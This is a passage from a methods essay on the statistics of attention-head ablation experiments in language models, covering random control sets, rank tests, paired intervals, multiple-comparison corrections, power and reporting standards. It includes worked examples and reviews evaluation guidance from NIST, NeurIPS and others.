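Kadir and Sonntag tested the same 100 heads of a model that reads images and text in two ways. First, they forced the heads to attend either to the picture that showed the right answer or to a wrong one. This changed the probability of the right answer by 0.148 (interval over 400 test items 0.114 to 0.183), but layer-matched random sets changed it by 0.147 on average (p = 0.43). Second, they blocked the same heads from attending to the image. The effect was 0.126 (interval 0.086 to 0.165), and none of 250 random sets matched it.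 Both intervals are far from zero, but only the blocking test distinguishes these heads from random ones.

An experiment with one control set can give an interval for the contrast but provides little evidence about how unusual the candidate is. *ObserverBench* (2026) selected eight heads from 784 and paired each with a matched control head from the same layer. On 256 separate prompts, ablating the selected heads did much more damage than ablating the controls, with a paired interval that excluded zero. This is good evidence that the difference between these two sets of heads holds on new prompts of the same kind. But a rank test with only one control set cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

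### How many control sets are enough

The average control drop is an estimate, because the researcher tested only some of the possible random sets. With a standard deviation of 3 points between sets, the average has a standard error of 3/√5 = 1.3 points for five sets and 0.3 points for 99. The researcher can combine this with the standard error from the questions by adding their squares and taking the square root. With five control sets, the standard error of the contrast is √(3.9² + 1.3²) = 4.1 points.

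| Control sets | Standard error of their average | Standard error of the contrast | 95% interval for the contrast | Share of random sets that could match the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 1.4 to 20.6 | up to 95% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 to 19.0 | up to 45% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 to 18.7 | up to 14% |
| 99 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 to 18.6 | up to 3% |

The last column gives a 95% upper limit for the case where no control set matches the candidate. This limit falls steeply as the number of control sets grows, while the interval for the contrast hardly changes after the first five. So five control sets are nearly enough to estimate the average damage from random ablation, but far too few to show that the candidate is unusual.

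The figures for the contrast are approximate and slightly overstate the uncertainty, because part of the 3-point spread between control sets is response noise that the question-level contrasts already include. The researcher can also combine the two sources of uncertainty in one bootstrap. As in the pigeonhole bootstrap, each resample draws 60 questions and 99 control sets independently. Every resample keeps the candidate. This gives an interval for the contrast with all layer-matched sets, whereas resampling only the questions treats the 99 tested sets as fixed.

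With few control sets, the estimate of their standard deviation is also unreliable. If the true value is 3 points, an estimate from five sets will fall between about 1 and 5 points in 95% of experiments. Across that range, the candidate's 11-point lead would equal anywhere from about 2 to more than 10 estimated standard deviations.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, had this problem. Xu grouped heads that were active on the same inputs, ablated each group, and compared the increase in loss (a measure of prediction error) with the increases from ablating five random sets of the same size. For one group in the model OLMo 1B, the increase was 36 standard deviations above the controls' average. Xu attributes this figure to the controls' very low variance, as the five sets happened to have almost the same effect. For another group in the same model, the increase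 was 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.69 for the controls, or 1.83 standard deviations above their average. The two z-scores differ by a factor of about 20, but the rank-based p-value is 1/6 in both cases, because none of the five controls increased the loss as much as the group it was compared with.

### When the claim fails

Suppose instead that, in the same experiment, ablating the candidate lowers accuracy by 6 points, from 70% to 64%. The drop has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, so its standard error is 2.6 points and its interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1. Without controls, the researcher would correctly report that ablating these heads significantly reduces accuracy.

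The random ablations again lower accuracy by 4 points on average, so the contrast is 2 points. If its standard deviation across questions is also 20, its interval runs from −3.1 to 7.1. Of the 99 control sets, 24 lower accuracy at least as much as the candidate does, so the p-value is 25/100 = 0.25. The experiment provides no good evidence that the candidate matters more than other heads in the same layers.

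The average drop for the controls also has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, so its interval runs from −1.1 to 9.1 and just includes zero, while the candidate's interval just excludes it. Ablating the candidate therefore had a significant effect and ablating random heads did not. This does not show that the effect is specific to the candidate, because the two drops differ by only 2 points.

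Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against this inference in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In a 2005 blog post on the same mistake, Gelman compares an effect of 25 with one of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect has a p-value of 0.012, while the smaller one only equals its standard error. Yet the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

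The problem also affects results further from the threshold. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most readers would take as strong evidence and no evidence. They correspond to z-scores of 2.8 and 1.3. If they came from two identical, independent experiments, the results would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, examined 53 articles claiming that a treatment or other factor affected males and females differently. Only 16 reported a significant test of that difference. In 24 others, the claim was based on separate tests for each sex that led to different conclusions.

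The same reasoning can produce a false claim that a component serves only one task. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* discusses an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a game involving trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, but they had not tested the difference between the two effects. An ablation study would make the same mistake if it found a significant drop on the target task and a non-significant drop on an off-target task, then concluded that the component serves only the target task without testing the difference between the drops.

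The remedy is to calculate the difference on each question and give it its own interval, as the researcher did for the 11-point contrast. A reader who has only the published standard errors can use a formula from Miller:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

In the invented example, both drops have a standard error of 2.6 points and the two sets of question scores have a correlation of 0.5, so the standard error of the difference between the drops is also 2.6 points. A reader who doesn't know the correlation can set it to zero, which gives 3.7 points. This usually overstates the uncertainty, because the two ablations tend to lower scores on the same questions.

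### Several candidates or several measures

A p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence if it is the smallest of many. If a researcher runs seven independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives this figure for an experiment with three factors, which has three main effects and four interactions to test. An ablation study can easily involve more tests if the researcher tries several sets of heads, several tasks, and both accuracy and log-probability.

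The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The Holm method controls the same risk but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any result lower than the one before it to match. The table shows both corrections for four invented candidates with 99 controls each.

| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
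|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Candidate C is significant at the 5% level with the Holm method but not with the Bonferroni correction. Holm never gives a larger p-value than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values. With more than five candidates, 99 controls are too few for any candidate to reach 0.05 after correction.

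Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals. With two comparisons, each gets a 97.5% interval, so that both intervals contain their true values in at least 95% of experiments. If the researcher in the first example had also measured log-probability, the interval for the 11-point contrast would be 2.3 to 19.7, about 14% wider than the 95% interval.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used such intervals when testing whether misleading text makes six open models give wrong answers to questions they otherwise get right. The text was either a false statement or a true one that didn't apply to the question, such as one about a different year. The study had two primary comparisons, one for each research question. The false statement led models to the wrong answer 46.1 percentage points more often than the inapplicable one, with a 97.5% interval from 41.9 to 50.0. When the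 correct information was also present, the difference was 20.1 points, with an interval from 17.6 to 22.6.

The correction makes no difference to these conclusions, because both effects are many standard errors from zero. The division into primary and exploratory results matters more. Wang and colleagues labelled all other results exploratory and gave them ordinary 95% intervals. In one of these results, the inapplicable statement misled models slightly more often when it came before the correct information than after it, by 0.89 points (interval 0.33 to 1.55). When they resampled 132 larger groups of related questions instead of the original 489, the interval included zero. Among dozens of uncorrected intervals, a few will exclude zero by chance, and a small effect like this one is a likely candidate.

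A correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when any one of several results would be enough for the claim, but not when the claim requires all of them. In the first example, the researcher needs both an interval above zero and a small p-value against the controls. This makes a false claim less likely than requiring only one, so neither test has to be stricter. If the researcher tried three measures and would have reported whichever gave the best result, the correction has to cover all three, even if only one appears in the paper.

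### What a null result rules out

The second outcome does not show that the candidate is no more important than random heads, because the experiment may have been too small to find a difference. The interval for the contrast runs from −3.1 to 7.1 points, so the data are evidence against a contrast of 10 points but not against one of 5.

A researcher can also calculate in advance how large an effect the experiment is likely to find. Miller defines the minimum detectable effect for a given significance level and power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect exists. For a 5% level and 80% power, it is

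minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The second outcome has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the minimum detectable effect is 7.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 2 points, the researcher would need (2.8 × 20/2)², or about 785 questions. Given the earlier within-question variance of 0.11, unlimited responses to the same 60 questions would lower the minimum only from 7.2 to 6.2 points.

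Adding responses helps much more when the experiment starts with only one per question. In Miller's example, an evaluation has 198 questions, and each of the two models has a within-question variance of 1/6. Going from one response per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5.

A small experiment also exaggerates the effects it does find. Suppose the true contrast were 5 points and the standard error 3.9, as in the first outcome. The estimate would have to exceed 7.6 points to be significant, which would happen about one time in four. The significant estimates would average about 10 points, twice the true contrast. The 11 points in the first outcome could therefore be an overestimate, especially if other researchers ran similar experiments and published only the significant ones.

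To argue that an effect is negligible, a researcher can use an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher decides the largest effect in either direction that would count as negligible. The researcher then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within those limits, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the second outcome, the 90% interval runs from −2.2 to 6.2 points. This would support the claim that the contrast is negligible if the limit had been set at 10 points either way, but would leave the question open if it had been set at 5.

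The rank test has its own limit, which adding more questions cannot remove. If the control drops follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3, about 5% of them exceed 9 points and roughly a quarter are at least 6 points. A candidate whose true drop is 6 points will therefore look ordinary among the controls, even though 785 questions would probably be enough to show that it does more damage than the average random set.

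The same limit applies to the specificity test in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. To reach p = 0.05, the selected heads' effect on copying had to exceed their effect on arithmetic by about 0.163 nats, which is 40% of their effect on copying. A real but moderate preference for copying could therefore go undetected, because many random sets of heads also affect one task more than the other.

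## What a report should state

A reader can redo the calculations for an ablation experiment, which disables part of a model, only if the researchers publish the counts and standard errors behind them. Several organisations now advise evaluators on what to publish, but nearly all of this advice is voluntary, and it covers benchmark scores rather than ablation experiments.

### Existing guidance

Miller proposes that the usual table of scores also give the number of questions and, in parentheses, each score's standard error. Where questions come in groups, Miller adds the number of clusters. For each pair of models, Miller would also report the paired difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation between the two models' question scores. The table below combines these formats, using Miller's scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. All figures except the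 counts and correlations are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | – | 65.5 (0.7) | 63.0 (0.7) | +2.5 (0.7) | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | – | 83.6 (3.2) | 86.7 (3.0) | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to 1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3 (1.6) | 78.0 (1.5) | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to 0.7 | 0.37 |

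A reader can use the correlation to check the standard error of the difference. For MATH, √(0.7² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.50) is 0.7, which matches the table. For HumanEval, the standard errors and correlation imply 2.6 points, but the table gives 2.1. With 2.6, the interval would run from −8.3 to 2.1. These data are invented, but in a real report such an inconsistency would be a reason to ask for the question scores.

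Miller's formats are one researcher's recommendations. NIST's practices carry more institutional weight but are also voluntary. NIST released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, quotes from the draft's three practices on analysis and reporting. Practice 3.1, on statistical analysis, identifies the sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of questions as two sources of variation in a score. It also warns that the analysis may leave out variation from other sources, such as prompt format. Practice 3.2 advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results",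 and Practice 3.3 covers how to qualify claims based on the results.

The draft treats the number of responses per question as a setting to balance against cost. The Princeton researchers want firmer wording that would require repeated runs and have evaluators publish the variance across runs for each task. They point out that one model may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same accuracy fails different tasks in each run, and they consider this difference important. Readers could also use these variances to estimate the intraclass correlation.

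NIST AI 800-3, the report by Keller and colleagues, is a finished publication but sets no rules. NIST summarises it as a case for "explicitly adopting a model for analyzing evaluation results and disclosing related assumptions". For a cluster bootstrap, the main assumption to disclose is that the clusters are independent draws from the population of interest. A report that uses a mixed model should also state how it assumes question difficulty is distributed. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much better people can carry out a task with help from AI.

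The broadest international guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a document on automated evaluations for third-party evaluators. The Network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed the document, its first on best practice, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

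The Network recommends several responses per question, a power analysis to choose the number of questions, and "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals". It does not specify a unit of resampling, so an evaluator who pools all the responses could claim to have followed this advice. The Network is more specific about separating data, advising evaluators to refine prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. It calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work.

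The document is advisory. It mentions a stricter one, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies choose whether to sign that code.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every submission. According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the organisers used it in 2021 to ask whether authors had reported error bars, for example across random seeds. By 2023 they also accepted "other information about the statistical significance" of the experiments.

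Authors have to answer the checklist question about error bars, but they don't have to report them. In 2021, NeurIPS told authors that "no" was acceptable with a proper justification, such as the amount of computation required. The same rule appears in *paper information checklist*, a copy of the authors' guide printed in April 2026. Space is no obstacle, since the checklist does not count towards the nine-page limit in the 2026 NeurIPS template.

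### How much current reports leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how complete public reporting is. They merged existing databases into one record that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the evaluation, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.

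Developers' own reports were the least complete. For results reported by both a developer and an outside party, the developers' reports had none of the basic fields filled in, and the outside reports had 16.6%. These figures cover only structured records in the databases, so they may miss details published in a paper or blog post.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Reports often omit the numbers needed to judge whether such a gap matters. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once on HumanEval's 164 problems, the model solves half of them, and half the variance lies within questions. The difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.125/164), or 3.9 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance.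 On the 5,000 questions in MATH, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the same gap would almost certainly mean the organisations had used different settings.

The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test. This is an imperfect measure of how many papers fail to report uncertainty, because a paper can report an interval without a test. None of the headline figures from Reuel and colleagues concerns missing error bars.

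### Proposals for ablation controls

None of these documents appears to require ablation controls. Miller and NIST address measuring and comparing benchmark scores, and the Network's guidance covers only automated evaluations, mainly of capabilities. The NeurIPS question on error bars applies to ablation papers, but an author could answer "yes" without disabling any randomly chosen components as a control.

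The requirements come from individual studies. Huang proposes held-out prompts, hook tests, layer-matched random sets and an off-target task. Kousar and Zia propose shuffled changes of equal size, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes randomised networks. No standards body has adopted these proposals, and the studies tested them on only a few models.

### A minimum report

The table below combines the statistical guidance with the proposals for controls. Each item prevents an error that a reader could not otherwise detect.

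| What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Estimand: accuracy on these questions, or on the population they represent | Reading an interval for one as an interval for the other |
| Numbers of questions, responses per question and clusters | Counting repeated responses as separate evidence |
| Resampling unit, number of resamples and type of interval | Trusting an interval that ignores shared passages or templates |
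| Paired contrast between candidate and control ablations, with its own interval | Inferring a difference because one drop is significant and the other is not |
| Unparseable and missing responses in each condition, and how they were scored | Mistaking a format failure for a lost ability |
| Where the hook acts, what replaces the output, and the result of a hook that changes nothing | Attributing to one component the effect of disturbing several |
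| Pool for the controls, properties matched, number of sets drawn and the effect of each set | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect, or a few lucky draws for a rare one |
| Questions used to choose the candidate | Reporting an effect that selection has inflated |
| All candidates, tasks and measures tried, and which were primary | Presenting the best of many results as the only one |
| Scores for every question, condition and response, with cluster labels | Leaving errors in the analysis that nobody else can find |

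Researchers should say what an error bar represents, because a bar of one standard error in each direction is about half as wide as a 95% interval. Developers who publish error bars almost always use standard errors, according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A reader who takes such a bar for a 95% interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is. Miller recommends printing standard errors in tables, which doesn't cause this problem if the table is labelled.

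Choosing the candidate on separate questions leaves fewer for the final test, so the report should give the size of both sets. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With 300 questions and an 80–20 split, only 60 remain for the final test, so the standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as with all 300. The Network adds that the number of questions in the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage. If 100 questions are enough to rank the heads, the researcher can keep the other 200 for the test.

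A study can list its comparisons in a few sentences. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) names the tests in its primary group, such as those for answer consistency and citation rate, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them. It labels the rest exploratory and gives their uncorrected p-values. Readers can therefore count the tests and apply a different correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/*m*. That result and all those before it count as significant. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%. It suits a search through hundreds of heads for candidates to retest, where a few false leads do little harm. For a claim about one particular set of heads, the Holm method is safer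 because it limits the chance of even one false positive.

The published data should have a row for each response, with columns for the question, cluster, condition, control set and score. Another analyst can then resample by template instead of question, or leave out a control set that looks unusual. If the questions must stay private to keep them out of training data, the researcher can replace their text with ID numbers, since these calculations don't use the wording.

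### An example

The following paragraph reports the invented experiment with 60 held-out questions and four candidate heads. The counts and accuracies are the same as before, and any details not given earlier are also invented.

> The estimand is the difference in accuracy between ablating four candidate heads and ablating random heads from the same layers, over the population of questions that the test set represents. The candidates had the largest effects on 240 other questions, none of which shares a passage or template with the 60 test questions. The model answered each test question ten times intact, ten times with the candidates ablated and ten times with each of 99 random sets ablated. Each set had two heads in each of the candidates' two layers. The ablation hook replaced each head's output, before the output projection, with its mean over the 240 selection questions. A hook that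 changed nothing left all token probabilities the same. Accuracy was 70% intact, 55% with the candidates ablated and 66% on average with random heads ablated. The estimated difference was 11 points (standard error 3.9; 95% percentile interval 3.4 to 18.6; 10,000 resamples of the 60 questions, each its own cluster). The largest drop for any random set was 12 points, compared with 15 for the candidates (Monte Carlo p = 0.01). Responses without a readable answer counted as wrong. They made up 1.0% of responses intact, 4.5% with the candidates ablated and 1.2% with random heads ablated. Excluding them reduces the difference to about 9 points. This was the only candidate set, task and measure tested. Without an off-target task, the experiment does not show that the heads serve this task in particular. The data release contains the scores for all 60,600 responses, with question and control-set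 labels.

The paragraph has fewer than 300 words, and most of them could go in an appendix. The figures for unreadable answers matter for interpreting the result, because about two of the 11 points depend on how the researcher scored them. The statement about the missing off-target task limits the claim to what the controls can support.

### The cost of computation

The strongest practical objection is that the controls in this example account for 59,400 of the 60,600 responses. That is a minor expense for a small model that answers in one token, as in Huang's study, but for a large model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before each answer, the controls could cost far more than the rest of the experiment.

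Most items in the minimum report need no extra responses. A researcher can count clusters, describe the hook, list the comparisons and resample the questions using information they already have. The random ablations require many extra responses, but a researcher can greatly reduce the total by collecting fewer per set.

Collecting one response per question instead of ten for the 99 control sets takes 5,940 responses and reduces the experiment's total by 88%. The extra response noise would probably raise the p-value from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.03. Keeping ten responses per question but drawing only 19 sets would take 11,400 responses and could not give a p-value below 0.05. So for a fixed control budget, testing more sets with fewer responses each is better here.

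A statistical model can also reduce the number of responses needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes success rates across tasks with a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. Its estimates from five trials per task were close to a reference based on 80. The method was designed for repeated evaluations of one fixed system. It might reduce the responses needed for each condition, but it cannot replace the random sets, because responses to one ablation don't show how much damage other ablations would do, however many are collected.

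Some researchers lack the resources for even the less demanding design. The Network leaves open whether evaluations that use less computation can count as good practice, and which items evaluators with few resources should prioritize. In an ablation, a researcher who can run only a few random sets should claim at most that the result differs from the average for random sets.

### Whether a checklist becomes a formality

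Recht considers the 2021 NeurIPS question reasonable, because many learning algorithms are random and it is worth knowing whether a result is stable. He objects to the longer rules that followed, which he calls "statistics creep". Reuel and colleagues write that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work between teams and have seldom caught on.

*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a blog post, responds to criticism of this kind. Its author shares the worry that statistics can lend "a guise of rigor where it doesn't really exist", but argues that critics who reject better reporting of uncertainty should explain how else to bring claims into line with the evidence. Without an alternative, readers will still see error bars and not know what they represent.

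This reply supports reporting in general more than it supports checklists. A question that authors can answer with "yes" easily becomes a formality. Al Mofael and colleagues gave no figures for the random ablations in their study of negation, yet they could truthfully have ticked a box for random controls. The minimum report therefore calls for numbers, names and locations that a reader can check. Researchers can still fill these in carelessly, but readers can challenge a wrong number more easily than a wrong "yes".

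Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the effort of filling in a card by extracting information from existing records, and they consider a partly completed card useful. Ablation studies could do the same. A short program can calculate the counts, missing responses, contrasts and intervals from the question-level data, and copy the layer and position of each hook from the code. The researcher would then write only the parts that need judgement: the estimand, why they chose the controls, how they chose the candidate, and what else they tried.
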